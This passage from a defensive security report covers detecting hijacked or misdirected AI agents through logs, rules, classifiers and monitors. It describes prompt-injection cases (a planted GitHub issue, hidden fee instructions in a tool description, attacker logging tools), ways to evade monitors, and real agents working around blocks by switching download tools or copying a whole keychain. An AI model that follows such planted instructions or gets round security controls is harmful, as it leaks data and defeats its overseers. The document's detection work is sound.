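The agent usually reads the outside text before the private data, but the rule should match either order. Private data stays in the model's context, so instructions planted in text the agent reads later can still reach it.

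*MCP Tools* (Beretta, Carlock and Pease) describes a demonstration by the security firm Invariant Labs. A developer asked an agent to check the open issues in a public code repository. One issue contained a request for a chapter about the project's author and said that the author did not care about privacy. The agent searched the developer's private repositories and put personal data into a proposed change to the public one. Each step was a normal use of the code-hosting tools, and the planted request contained no technical commands for a filter to catch. In another example in the article, a support ticket refers to API keys as "apples".

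Keyword filters are weak here, but this rule would flag nearly every session of a support agent, whose normal work is to read customers' emails, look up their records and reply to them. The team can narrow the rule by checking whether the private data belongs to the person receiving the reply. If the agent sends one customer's records to another, it has leaked data, whatever the cause. If it does so after reading a ticket that requested those records, an attack is the best explanation.

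An agent can send data out by calling an attacker's tool, as well as through an email or a public page. In *Log-To-Leak* (2026), planted instructions make an agent finish its normal calls and then make one more, to an attacker's logging tool. The user sees much the same answer as before, but the trace contains an extra `save_logs` call. In *ContextLeak* (2026), the attacker writes a tool's name and description so that the agent chooses the tool and passes its prompt and conversation as arguments, without any extra instruction in a document. The rule should therefore count arguments sent to any outside party's tool server as data leaving the organisation.

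Network rules provide some backup when the trace is incomplete. Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* alerts when an AI tool encodes data before making a connection. Its guidance for analysts includes checking whether the data looks like credential files or tokens. Workflows that encode files before an upload also trigger the rule. Elastic's *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* covers unfamiliar destinations, but only on macOS.

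Checking the outgoing text for known secrets can also miss leaks because, according to *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, an agent can encode or paraphrase the secret, or leak it a little at a time over several turns. Elastic's analysts consider sequence rules in general easier to evade than alerts on a single outcome. For example, an attacker could store private data in the agent's memory and send it in a later session that has neither mark. Even so, this sequence is worth tracking because each call in it may be harmless alone.

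### Weakening logs, settings or permission prompts

Cloud audit logs record many changes that weaken logging. Elastic's catalogue includes a rule that detects the deletion of AWS flow logs, which record a network's connections. The host's log records changes to an agent's settings files and the options used to start the agent.

```
weakened_guard:
  alert if anyone stops or deletes a log that covers an agent,
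        edits an agent's settings or list of tool servers,
        or starts an agent with approval prompts off
    unless it happens in a registered sandbox
      or during an approved update
```

Elastic's *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* flags start-up options that let a coding agent act without asking for approval. Splunk's *Linux Auditd AI CLI Permission Override Activated* does the same using Linux audit logs. Developers often use these options for convenience, and automated builds may need them because no one is there to approve actions, so the alert mostly indicates exposure to attack. If the agent opens credential files or contacts an unknown address soon after starting, an analyst should treat the session as a possible attack.

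Command-line rules miss a permission change made in a settings file. Elastic's rule *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File* covers such files on macOS and Windows, including the lists of MCP servers that an agent loads. Software updates, editor extensions and project downloads can trigger it, so the analyst should look at the new setting. If the setting lists an unknown tool server and the agent then contacts it, that is strong evidence of compromise.

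This rule alerts only on a program that hasn't recently been seen changing these files. That works for malware editing an agent's settings from outside. But an agent that often updates its own settings will already be in the history, so the rule may not alert when planted instructions make that agent add a hostile server. The query also misses newly created files because it matches only changes to existing ones. A team can avoid both problems by comparing the settings with an approved copy, whichever program changed them.

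### The six rules side by side

| Rule | Event and log | Commonest harmless explanation | Fact that would confirm an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| `secret_read` | Credential read, in the host's or secrets store's log | Debugging a failed connection | An outsider's text asks for the secret, or the agent uses it outside the task |
| `new_origin` | First identity call or new network, in the cloud audit log | New automation or a changed network route | The agent's host has no matching request, and the address is foreign |
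| `privilege_gain` | Role change, new administrator or privileged container, in the identity or Kubernetes log | Routine deployment | No change request exists, and the agent followed an outsider's instruction |
| `lasting_access` | New key, account, job or startup entry, in the identity or host's log | An installer or account set-up | Someone uses the new access from elsewhere, or the entry runs unknown code |
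| `read_then_send` | Outside text, private data and an outgoing call, in the agent's trace | Normal customer support | The data belongs to someone else, and the outside text requested it |
| `weakened_guard` | Deleted log, edited settings or skipped prompts, in the cloud or host's log | An update, or a build with no person present | The new setting leads to an unknown server, or a theft follows |

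### Signs of an automated loop

Hugging Face's responders also noticed behaviour that did not look like a careful human's. According to Elastic's summary, the intruding agent repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled actions with malformed or pointless commands, and used methods no person would choose. It left encryption keys behind, and its searches included benchmark names, which revealed its goal.

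An alarm on repeated or malformed commands would constantly fire on harmless internal agents, because they are automated loops themselves. An agent may repeat a successful query because the result has dropped out of its context, or get a command's syntax wrong and try again. These signs help distinguish a machine from a person, but the security team already knows that its agents are machines. Elastic recommends using the signs as context for other alerts, not as rules that block anything on their own.

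These patterns are more informative on accounts that no agent should be using. If an employee's account issues the same command twice within seconds, then a malformed one, and continues at that pace for an hour, software is probably using the account. Once another alert has fired, an unusual search term may also show what the intruder wants.

An agent that shows none of these patterns may still be compromised, because an agent can be careful. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent was mapping out what it could do and behaving somewhat cautiously.

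### Changed tool descriptions

A poisoned tool may never appear in the call log, like the metrics tool in CrowdStrike's email example. Beretta and colleagues give the example of `daily_quote`, a tool whose description contains hidden instructions for the model to add a 0.5% fee to every payment and send the money to another account. This can work even if the agent never calls `daily_quote`.

A server's operator can make such a change after a customer has approved the tool, and the agent's application may not ask for approval again. None of the six rules covers this, so it needs a check of its own:

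```
tool_changed:
  at approval, store a hash of each tool's name, description,
    inputs and examples
  each time an agent fetches the list of tools, compute the hashes again
  if one differs, alert and withhold that tool until someone reviews it
```

The hash also catches changes that a reviewer could overlook, such as invisible characters that the model can still read. Most alerts will come from routine edits, such as a maintainer correcting a description or adding an option. A change is suspicious if the new text contains instructions to read a file, hide something from the user or change how the agent uses another tool. Input fields need the same scrutiny, because a name like `summary_of_environment_details` may lead a model to fill in private information without any instruction.

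CrowdStrike recommends strengthening this control by requiring signed tool descriptions, fixing each tool at an approved version and allowing upgrades only after review. The hash check misses changes made only to the server's code, and none of these measures helps if the description was hostile from the start. Beretta and colleagues show that a language model can screen descriptions for hidden instructions. Theirs flagged several poisoned examples and passed a plain addition tool, but they call it a demonstration that is not ready for production.

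### A support session that goes wrong

In this invented session, a company asks its support agent to summarise the open tickets for an internal channel. The agent works under the account `svc-support`. The session lasts 89 seconds.

| Call | Time | What the agent does | Rule that fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:02 | Lists 14 open tickets | None |
| 2 | 09:00:06 | Reads ticket 8812, about a double charge | None; session marked "outside text" |
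| 3 | 09:00:15 | Reads the deployment notes on its machine | None |
| 4 | 09:00:21 | Opens a file holding the cloud key of `deploy-bot` | `secret_read`; session marked "private data" |
| 5 | 09:00:30 | Uses that key to ask AWS which account it belongs to | `new_origin` |
| 6 | 09:00:41 | Lists the available roles | None |
| 7 | 09:00:55 | Uses the key to give `svc-support` the billing administrator role | `privilege_gain` |
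| 8 | 09:01:12 | Reads the billing records of all customers | None |
| 9 | 09:01:31 | Posts some of those records as a reply to ticket 8812 | `read_then_send` |

The identity call sets off `new_origin` because `deploy-bot` had never made one before. If its normal deployments began with that call, the rule would fire only if the network was also new. Calls 6 and 8 set off no rule, but together they match a pattern that CrowdStrike suggests flagging, in which an agent asks about privileges and then requests data that only an administrator should see. The session creates no key or account, so `lasting_access` doesn't fire either, but the billing role will remain after the session ends and someone has to remove it.

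The cloud log records calls 5 and 7 under `deploy-bot`, so an analyst with only that log will see a deployment account changing a role, which may be part of its job. The agent's trace links both calls to the support session.

The four alerts would be identical whether the agent was compromised or misdirected. If ticket 8812 contains instructions for the assistant to collect billing records and post them in its reply, an outsider planted those instructions. If the customer only complained about a double charge, the agent may have decided to investigate and gone much too far, rather like the agent in the university lab.

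The alerts could also come too late. Elastic's rule for sensitive files and its rules for identity calls run every five minutes, so the alert for the stolen key could easily arrive after the agent had posted the billing records. To stop call 9, the application would have to apply `read_then_send` before carrying out the call, or suspend the session as soon as `secret_read` fired at call 4.

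## How harmless agents set off the same alarms

The rules that would catch that support session also fire on agents doing their jobs. The most detailed public account is *When AI agents look like attackers*, from Sophos, a security vendor whose software watches how programs behave on customers' Windows machines. For seven days in June 2026, Sophos counted how many machines had each rule fire on activity started by coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. A laptop that set off the same rule all week counted once.

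Some of Sophos's rules block an action and others silently record it. The mix was quite different for each:

| Blocking rules | Share | Silent rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential access (reaching for stored passwords and keys) | 56.2% | Evasion (avoiding detection) | 38.5% |
| Execution (running code in ways attackers do) | 28.8% | Command and control (traffic like an intruder's link to a server) | 34.0% |
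| Programs with a low reputation | 4.1% | Execution | 11.1% |

Sophos attributes the silent hits to agents making network calls, starting other programs and using command lines that resemble an attacker's. The low-reputation programs it examined did not appear malicious. An agent that compiles and runs a new program could easily trigger a rule that flags low-reputation programs, because the program has not appeared on any other machine.

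These are shares of alerts, and they can't be converted into a false-positive rate because Sophos doesn't report how many agent sessions ran without setting off a rule. It doesn't report the number of machines either. The published shares for blocking rules require a total of at least 73, counting a machine once for each category it appears in. The real total may be much larger, but the percentages could come from a few dozen machines. The Hacker News (2026) also cautions that one vendor's customers are not the whole industry. Sophos worked from endpoint events, so it could see the agents' commands but not the tasks behind them.

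### What the agents were doing

One rule accounted for 42.6% of the blocked credential access. It fires when a program uses Windows' data-protection service to decrypt credentials stored by a browser, which password-stealing malware also does. In the case Sophos describes, Claude Code was using GStack, a popular pack of add-on skills for coding agents. GStack's `/browse` skill, which lets an agent operate a web browser, had started PowerShell, a Windows command shell, to decrypt the data. Sophos concludes that the agent was almost certainly automating a browser session for its user, but that the rule was still right to fire. Sophos doesn't report what the user had asked for or which accounts the credentials were for.

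Another Claude Code session looked more suspicious. The agent closed the user's browser, probably because a running browser locks its files, and ran a Python script that read the browser's credential store. It also ran `cmdkey /list`, which lists the logins saved in Windows without showing the passwords. The script's name, `decrypt_wp_pass.py`, suggests an attempt to recover a forgotten password, perhaps for a WordPress site, but Sophos doesn't establish whose password it was. The user had started the agent with the option that skips permission prompts.

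Codex set off alarms by trying to download a Python installer. It started with `certutil`, a Windows tool for managing certificates that attackers often use to download files. Sophos blocked the command, and a second later Codex tried again with a different output path. About ten minutes after that it made several more attempts, then switched to `bitsadmin`, another built-in tool that attackers also use this way. Sophos blocked that too.

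The installer came from python.org, Python's official site, so the download was legitimate. But defenders used to treat switching tools after being blocked as a sign of a live intruder, since a simple malicious script doesn't adapt. Sophos now considers such switching routine for harmless agents. Its log doesn't show why the agent needed Python or whether it got the installer another way.

In the case Sophos could not explain, Cursor tried to write a script into the Windows startup folder, where it would run every time the user logged in. The file was called `Launch-EZConvert-ConsoleOnly.vbs`, so the agent may have been setting up an application to start automatically. Sophos blocked the write but did not have the script's contents, and the name alone can't confirm this because an attacker can give a file any name.

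Some alerts come from old rules. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch PowerShell commands that attackers had disguised by formatting text in a particular way. Agents now write PowerShell in a similar style, and Sophos has tightened the rule to reduce false alarms.

### Other measurements from 2026

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) goes further than Sophos by classifying the alerts. Fishbein, writing for the security vendor Intezer, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many companies and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Of these, 94.1% came from legitimate activity, 5.8% from risky use and 0.02% from real attacks.

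That last share is roughly 15 alerts, and none of them involved a company's own agent. The real attacks were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait, so "AI-related" covers much more than agents' tool calls.

Fishbein's figures are good evidence that most of these alerts are harmless, but weaker evidence that compromised agents are rare, because Intezer classified the alerts itself and had no category for cases it couldn't resolve. If planted instructions make an agent do something that looks like ordinary development work, the alert could end up among the 94.1%.

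The automated handling of the same alerts is another reason for caution. Intezer's system classified 79.8% of them as benign but closed 81.7% without showing them to an analyst, so it must have closed at least about 1,400 that it had not classified as benign.

Severity labels were not much help. A single detection at one customer produced 55% of all the alerts with a "critical" verdict, and the cause was a developer's agent setting up a shell environment. Among the noisiest detections, between 77% and 99% of alerts were benign. (These shares describe precision, not a false-positive rate.)

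One detection did better, with only 37% of its alerts benign. It was written to catch ClickFix, a trick that gets people to run malicious commands themselves, but it was firing on coding agents that users had started with approval prompts off. Fishbein counts that as a real risk, which is why the detection's benign rate was low.

AI-related alerts grew by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June. Fishbein also mentions 18-fold growth over six months but doesn't reconcile the two figures.

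CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) gives a more striking figure that is harder to interpret. It describes detection leads triggered by AI agents as "tracking at 2.5x the rate" of leads triggered by humans. But CrowdStrike's press release says the agent leads *grew* at 2.5 times the rate, which could be true even if there were still very few of them. Expert Insights' *AI Agents Now Trigger Risky Endpoint Behavior At 2.5 Times The Rate* (2026) dates the figure to the first quarter of 2026 and presents it as a comparison between agents and people, which would require knowing how many agents and people there were.

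A lead is also only weak evidence of an intrusion. CrowdStrike's hunters get more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 142,000 leads. The 2.5 figure reflects how much material the hunters have to sort through.

Elastic's *13 million tool calls* reports on logs of its own developers' Cursor agents on more than 1,100 machines. Unlike the other sources' data, these logs include calls that set off no alarm. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one. Agents constantly read `.env` files, which hold a project's connection settings and often its passwords, so an alert on every such read would be useless. Elastic suggests looking at how many reads occur and where. If a machine normally shows about four reads of credential files a day, twenty in an hour from outside the project's folder are worth checking.

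Harmless agents also often use unfamiliar tools. The developers' agents used more than 300 MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users each, so a rule that treats rarely seen servers as suspicious would often fire on harmless activity. Elastic could in principle use these logs to calculate how often harmless agents set off a given rule, but it hasn't published such a rate. It also chose not to record prompts, so an analyst needs another source to find out what the agent was asked to do.

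### Questions that separate harmless from hostile

An analyst reviewing one of these alerts should first ask whether the task called for the action and whether the agent took more than it needed. Elastic reports that Claude Code reads its own login token from the macOS keychain, where the system keeps passwords, and that this is documented behaviour. Fishbein describes an agent that also needed its own token, along with some for cloud services, but got them by copying every secret in the keychain to a temporary file. Both agents had a reason to read some credentials, but the second had no reason to read the rest. Other programs might also have been able to read the copied secrets while the file existed.

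When a command looks alarming, the destination of the data often shows whether it is dangerous. In one of Fishbein's cases, Codex set off a detection for a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider control of a machine. The script was looking for a free port on the developer's own computer and starting a Python program there, and it contacted no outside machine. In another case, an AI code editor used the tunnelling service ngrok. Fishbein considers the intent benign, but the tunnel made something on the developer's machine reachable from the public internet.

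If a credential was exposed, the team should check whether anyone then used it outside the task. Finding no such use is only mildly reassuring, because a thief can wait before using it.

Blocking makes both of these checks harder. When Sophos stopped GStack from decrypting the browser's data, it also lost any chance of seeing where the data would have gone. Protecting a credential justifies that loss, but the analyst then has to rely on the agent's trace to find out what the agent was trying to do.

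Analysts can also learn from what an agent changes between attempts after a refusal. Codex changed its download tool but kept the same address and purpose. The agent in the university lab skipped a confirmation prompt and later tried an administrator command. Seeking more access, choosing a new target or trying to switch off the control that refused the call should count against the agent. Codex's retries were still attempts to get around a security control, and it would have been better to tell the user about the block.

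Fishbein points out that suspicious activity on a machine without its user's knowledge used to suggest that an attacker had taken it over. Now the user may have started an agent without knowing what commands it ran. It is therefore more useful for an analyst to ask whether the user started an agent, and what they asked it to do, than whether they ran the command themselves. Fishbein recommends running agents in a container or virtual machine, partly to separate their activity from the user's.

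An agent may be following planted instructions even when the user is genuine and the task is sensible. *Elastic Defend Alerts from GenAI Utility or Descendant*, detection.fyi's copy of an Elastic rule, advises analysts to check Cursor for recently installed extensions and, for the agent OpenClaw, to review installed skills and the conversation history. An outsider could have used any of these to influence a session that an employee started in good faith.

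### Sorting the cases

The answers put these cases into three groups, which need different treatment.

| Case | Group | Reason, or what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's desktop installer flagged as ransomware (Fishbein) | Harmless, silence narrowly | The installer has a valid signature from its maker |
| Codex's local script flagged as a reverse shell (Fishbein) | Harmless, silence narrowly | It only used the developer's own machine |
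| Claude Code reading its own token (Elastic) | Harmless, silence narrowly | Documented behaviour, limited to one keychain item |
| Codex downloading Python (Sophos) | Harmless, silence narrowly | The file came from the official site |
| GStack decrypting browser data (Sophos) | Risky, keep blocking | The data could open the user's accounts |
| Copying the whole keychain (Fishbein) | Risky, keep blocking | It exposed every stored secret to get a few |
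| Opening an ngrok tunnel (Fishbein) | Risky, keep blocking | It let outsiders reach the machine |
| Cursor's startup script (Sophos) | Unresolved | The contents of the script |
| Python script reading browser credentials (Sophos) | Unresolved | Whose password it was, and who asked for it |

The Python download is the most debatable entry. Sophos lists cycling through download tools among the behaviours that defenders are right to flag, whoever is responsible. The Hacker News is less concerned about noise from agents retrying downloads, and suggests narrowing such rules by the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of the download site. An exception based on the process alone would be too broad, since it would also exempt a hijacked Codex. An exception that also requires the download to come from python.org and the installer to have a valid signature would be reasonable, after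 testing. It may be simpler to give agents an approved way to install Python, so that they don't need `certutil`.

The risky group apparently consists of misdirected agents. For example, in one of Fishbein's cases, Cursor copied a program's memory to a file, probably while debugging, with a technique that attackers use to steal credentials. Fishbein doesn't say which program it was, but if it was the one that handles Windows logins, the file could have contained passwords.

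Silencing these alerts because the developer meant well would also let an attacker take the same actions unnoticed. The Hacker News makes this argument about credential stores, saying that an agent shouldn't be able to open them merely because it runs under a trusted user's account. It also recommends that administrators use managed settings to disable the mode that skips permission prompts. Developers who need browser automation could use a separate browser profile with no personal logins.

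Unresolved cases need their own category, because a team that files them as false alarms will make its rules look worse than they are and may dismiss a real intrusion. Elastic describes a difficult one from 23 July 2026. On a developer's Mac, programs running under Claude Code repeatedly checked a login page at a temporary public address until it responded, then sent a username and password and downloaded a spending summary. The session also opened a tunnel that exposed a program on the laptop to the internet, then installed LaunchAgents, files that tell macOS to start programs automatically, to keep the tunnel running. Some status messages were in Cyrillic, and tunnel and private-network software had been setting off malware alerts on the same machine since 20 July.

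All of this would fit either a developer who had asked Claude Code to publish a private dashboard and check that it worked, or an intruder setting up lasting access. Elastic leaves both explanations open and advises analysts to write down both when the evidence supports them. The Cyrillic messages don't help much in telling the two apart, since many developers write in Russian or Bulgarian.

The developer could say whether they started the session and what they asked for, and the dashboard's log might show whether anyone else signed in. The team can close the tunnel without waiting for those answers. Even if the developer wanted the dashboard online, the tunnel may have exposed an administrator's page to the internet, and the password was in the Mac's process log.

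## Judging whole sessions with baselines, classifiers and reviewing models

A detection rule checks one call or a short sequence of calls. An agent can trigger no rules even though its session doesn't fit its task, so security teams also score entire sessions. They can compare a session with the agent's past sessions, train a classifier on sessions people have labelled harmless or attacked, or ask a second AI model whether the calls fit the task.

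| | Baseline | Classifier | Reviewing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Tools, call rates, targets and call order, plus the agent's history | Similar features or the text of the calls, plus labelled examples | The task and the calls, often with the material the agent read |
| Output | How unusual the session is | How closely it resembles known attacks | A verdict, usually with a reason |
| Delay | Can update after every call | Often waits for the session to end | At least one extra model call per review |
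| Typical failure | Flags new but harmless work | Learns quirks of its training data | Doesn't know the organisation's own rules |

A simple baseline adds up how rare each event in a session is. If an event occurred in a share *p* of the agent's past sessions, it contributes log10(1/*p*):

`session score = sum of log10(1/p) over the events in the session`

Suppose the support agent that posted billing records had 1,000 earlier sessions. It posted a reply in 900 of them, so a reply adds only 0.05 to the score. It had never opened a credential file, asked AWS which account a key belonged to, or changed a role. A share of zero would make the score infinite, so the software treats each of these three events as if it had happened about once in 1,000 sessions, and each adds 3. The session scores a little over 9, compared with close to zero for an ordinary one.

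The sum treats events as independent, which they often aren't. An agent that reads a key usually then uses it, so the sum counts the same unusual behavior twice. The history also has to come from a single agent. If the invoice agent and the email agent share `svc-agents`, a baseline for that account won't flag either agent doing the other's work.

### Are agents regular enough for a baseline?

Insider-threat monitoring is used to detect employees who misuse their legitimate access. It records each person's usual hours, systems and download volumes, and flags departures from them. Some practitioners apply these methods to agents, which also hold valid credentials. Others object that agents vary too much between runs and that each model update changes their behavior. The evidence supports using these methods for agents with a fixed workflow, but partly supports the objections for other agents.

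*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a baseline under favourable conditions, using two agents. One matches a patient's symptoms to the right clinic departments, and the other routes purchase requests inside a car manufacturer. The software learns from harmless sessions which tools must be called before others and which can be called in any order. For example, the clinic agent always looks up symptom keywords before it asks for departments, but it can fetch the orthopaedics and psychiatry checklists in either order. A language model then summarises the sessions into conditions, such as that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. The software flags a new session if its calls come in an unfamiliar order or if the conditions don't hold.

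The system caught 96% of abnormal clinic sessions and 93% of abnormal purchasing sessions when the model DeepSeek-V3 wrote and checked the conditions. Liu and colleagues give no false-positive rate, but their other figures are consistent with a test of 300 harmless and 300 abnormal sessions per agent. On that assumption, the false-positive rate would be about 3% for the clinic and 7% for purchasing. The same calculation gives 36% and 22% with a smaller model, Gemma-3-27B, so the result depends heavily on which model does the summarising.

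The system also caught 132 of 140 altered call sequences in a technology company's vulnerability-scanning agent. Because all 140 were attacks, the 94.3% that Liu and colleagues report as accuracy is recall. That agent also had a largely fixed workflow of five stages, from gathering context to writing a report.

Coding agents are much less regular. Elastic's logs showed that they often use unfamiliar tool servers, so a departure from the baseline like a new server is weak evidence of compromise. A baseline of rates, such as credential reads per hour, can still work.

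How much an agent varies also depends on what one measures. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, gave four small models the same infrastructure tasks on two sets of hardware, with the same random seeds. The models proposed the same action both times in 96% to 100% of cases. They also had to copy a version number into each request, and two of them wrote a different number the second time in about 40% of cases. The tasks were short and the output format was tightly constrained, so a long session would probably vary more. Still, a baseline of which operations an agent performs should be steadier than a baseline of their exact arguments.

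The claim about model updates is harder to settle. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied one fixed set of rules to recorded runs from 22 model configurations. The rules fired on between 16.7% and 34.8% of harmless runs, depending on the model. This spread may support the claim less strongly than it appears to, because chance could account for much of it if every model had about as many harmless runs as GPT-4o, which had 123.

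*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) provides some contrary evidence. Using harmless sessions from eight models working on the same set of tasks, Zavrak tested whether a classifier could identify one particular model's sessions from tool names, response lengths and a hash of the arguments. The classifier did no better than guessing, but that model had few harmless sessions, so the test could have missed small differences in its behavior.

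A team can avoid relying on either claim by recording the model version in each trace. Before an update, it can run the same ordinary tasks on the old and new models to see which parts of the baseline change. Keeping a separate history for each type of task will also prevent a routine deployment from looking unusual in an agent that mostly answers questions.

Baselines can also learn from attacks. Liu and colleagues' software only adds to the relations it has learned, so if an attack gets into the history, later attacks that follow the same path look normal. It also compares conditions leniently, matching two sets if they share at least one similar item and any extra items don't affect the main behaviour. An extra blind-copy address on a routine report, as in CrowdStrike's example, might pass.

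### What Zavrak's classifiers could and couldn't detect

Zavrak's main dataset contained 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, covering 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. In the attacked sessions, someone had altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. Zavrak compared classifiers that used only metadata (the tool's name, a hash of the arguments and the length of the response) with classifiers that used the contents of each call. To prepare the contents, a small language model turned each call's arguments and response into lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings.

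Zavrak's main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two attacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.6, and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The attacked session scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

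| What the classifier saw | Test used new tasks | Training and test tasks overlapped |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.640 | 0.898 |
| Call contents | 0.891 | 0.992 |

The right-hand column comes from splitting the sessions at random, a common practice that inflates the result. Different tasks use different tools, so a classifier can learn to recognise tasks. If nearly all the training sessions that used the alarm tools happened to be attacked, it could learn to treat any use of those tools as a sign of attack. It would then do well on test sessions from the same tasks without having learned what an attack looks like. To prevent this, Zavrak put 70% of the tasks in training, 10% in a set for deciding when to stop training, and 20% in the test, with no task in more than one group.

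Overlap between training and test tasks added 0.258 to the metadata score and 0.101 to the contents score. An organisation should ask any vendor of a session classifier whether the test included tasks from the classifier's training data. The higher scores are unreliable even for an agent that repeats the same few tasks, because each task's mix of attacked and harmless sessions came from how the dataset was built.

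The 0.640 figure is rough. Zavrak reports it for two types of neural network, and for one of them it varied by about 0.1 between training runs. The gap between metadata and contents is large enough to remain despite that variation. The gap is also a problem for baselines, because in these tests the steadier features, such as which tools an agent calls, gave much less evidence of an attack than the text of the calls.

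#### From ranking to alerts

A team can't infer a classifier's false-positive rate from its AUROC. Zavrak's two best classifiers, XGBoost and a random forest, both combined many decision trees and ranked sessions almost equally well on new tasks, with AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.974. At the standard threshold, XGBoost caught 92.7% of attacked sessions and flagged 7.1% of harmless ones, while the random forest caught 96.6% but flagged 19.1%.

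Both did better than the neural networks, so most of the useful information was in the text rather than in the links between calls. They did much worse on a second dataset, where sessions were short and attacks were subtler. There, the four simpler classifiers caught 60% to 65% of attacks and flagged 21% to 31% of harmless sessions.

In the main dataset, 86% of sessions were attacked, so a program that called every session an attack would have been right 86% of the time. AUROC and the false-positive rate don't depend on this share, but precision does, and it would be lower in real use, where attacks are far rarer. The imbalance also left few harmless sessions to test on, about 120 if the split by tasks divided them evenly.

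Detection rates also depend on the mix of attacks. About 82% of the attacked sessions had both altered arguments and altered responses, which gives a classifier two chances to detect the attack. In one run, a neural network caught 87% of these sessions but only 37% of those in which just the arguments had changed. The lower rate is worrying for privileged calls, because an attacker may only need to alter a single file path or account name.

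The harmless sessions came from eight models, but all the attacked ones came from glm-4-flash, so a classifier that sees contents could partly be recognising how that model writes. This is another possible leak, and separating the tasks can't fix it. Zavrak acknowledges the problem and explains that the data contained too few harmless sessions from glm-4-flash to test for it. The classifier also read only the first 512 characters of each argument and response, so it would have missed instructions planted halfway down a long web page.

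Zavrak's classifiers work only on finished sessions. In the support example, the score would arrive after the agent had posted the billing records. The score is still useful for audits and for finding sessions that no rule flagged, but another control has to prevent the damage.

A classifier needs labelled attacks, which most organisations would have to stage. One of Zavrak's neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.94 on the main dataset when trained with all the labels, but only 0.80 with a tenth of them. Training first on harmless sessions alone, which are much easier to collect, gave no reliable benefit.

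### Why other detectors report anything from 0% to 67%

Zavrak also cites an earlier classifier, trained on 35,000 synthetic traces, that had a false-positive rate of 66.7% on harmless data. A detector that flagged two-thirds of all sessions at random would have the same false-positive rate and catch two-thirds of attacks, so recall means little without the false-positive rate.

Kekatos and colleagues tried formal monitors, which check a session against rules written in a precise logic. Unlike a filter that sees only the current call, these rules can refer to earlier events. One of them is, in words:

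`for every destructive action, someone must have approved it earlier`

The other four rules cover switching off protections, moving money, sending data out and changing settings or devices. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that tests whether planted text can hijack an agent. The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks on GPT-4o, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). With so few harmless runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is 22.0% to 37.8%.

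Much of that rate comes from how the recordings are structured. Every AgentDojo run has only one user message, which sets the task, so the user never gets to approve anything later. A rule that requires approval therefore fires on every payment or email it covers. In the banking tasks, where payments are normal, the monitors caught 97.4% of successful attacks and flagged 79.2% of harmless runs. In the travel tasks, they caught 16.5% and flagged 11.1%.

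An organisation that records approvals should get fewer false alarms, though Kekatos and colleagues couldn't measure how many fewer. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that requires agents to get confirmation before changing anything, they found approvals before the change in 52.5% of sessions. The benchmark has no labelled attacks, so they couldn't use it to measure a detection rate.

More specific rules reduced false alarms even without approvals. Kekatos and colleagues replaced a rule that flagged every bank transfer with one that flagged only transfers to payees who hadn't appeared in the account's records. False alarms fell from 11 to 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%.

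An attacker could exploit the new rule, however. When the researchers inserted a line that looked like an account record and named the attacker, the monitor accepted 94% of the transfers it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if the name came from a lookup the agent had actually made. This stopped the attack in every tested case with no loss of detection, but it wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the lookup tool.

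C-Trace, from *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026), is at the other extreme, having flagged no harmless dialogues in testing. But it looks for breaches of four GDPR principles, such as sending marketing emails without consent, and isn't designed to detect a compromised agent. Kahani and colleagues ran 50 ordinary dialogues and 50 in which the user volunteered sensitive information for each of four agents, and C-Trace blocked every violation.

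In that test, the monitor always correctly identified the types of personal data in a call. When the researchers made it add wrong data types at a rate of 10%, false alarms rose to 16% for the shopping agent and 8% for the airline agent. The medical agent's rate was 2%, and the banking agent's stayed at zero.

Even with perfect labels, zero in 50 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true false-positive rate is *p* and the dialogues are independent, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 50 is (1 − *p*)^50. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%:

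`(1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05`

A monitor that wrongly flags nearly 6% of harmless dialogues could therefore pass the test without a false alarm, although this would be somewhat unlikely. Pooling all 400 harmless dialogues lowers the upper limit on that rate to about 0.7%, but only if the rates are similar across the four agents and both kinds of dialogue. The noise test suggests that at least the agents differ.

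| Detector | Harmless sessions flagged | Bad sessions caught | Condition that shaped the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on call contents (Zavrak) | 7.1% | 92.7% | All attacks targeted one model |
| Earlier classifier, cited by Zavrak | 66.7% | Zavrak doesn't give it | Synthetic traces |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 (Liu and colleagues) | About 3% and 7%, by calculation | 96% and 93% | Two agents with fixed workflows |
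| Formal monitors (Kekatos and colleagues) | 29.3% | 70.1% | No recorded approvals |
| C-Trace (Kahani and colleagues) | 0 of 50 ordinary dialogues per agent | All | GDPR breaches, perfect data labels |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the detectors, because each was tested on different sessions and with a different definition of a bad session. None of the rates comes from an organisation's ordinary production traffic, where a security team would have to handle the alerts.

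### Reviewing models

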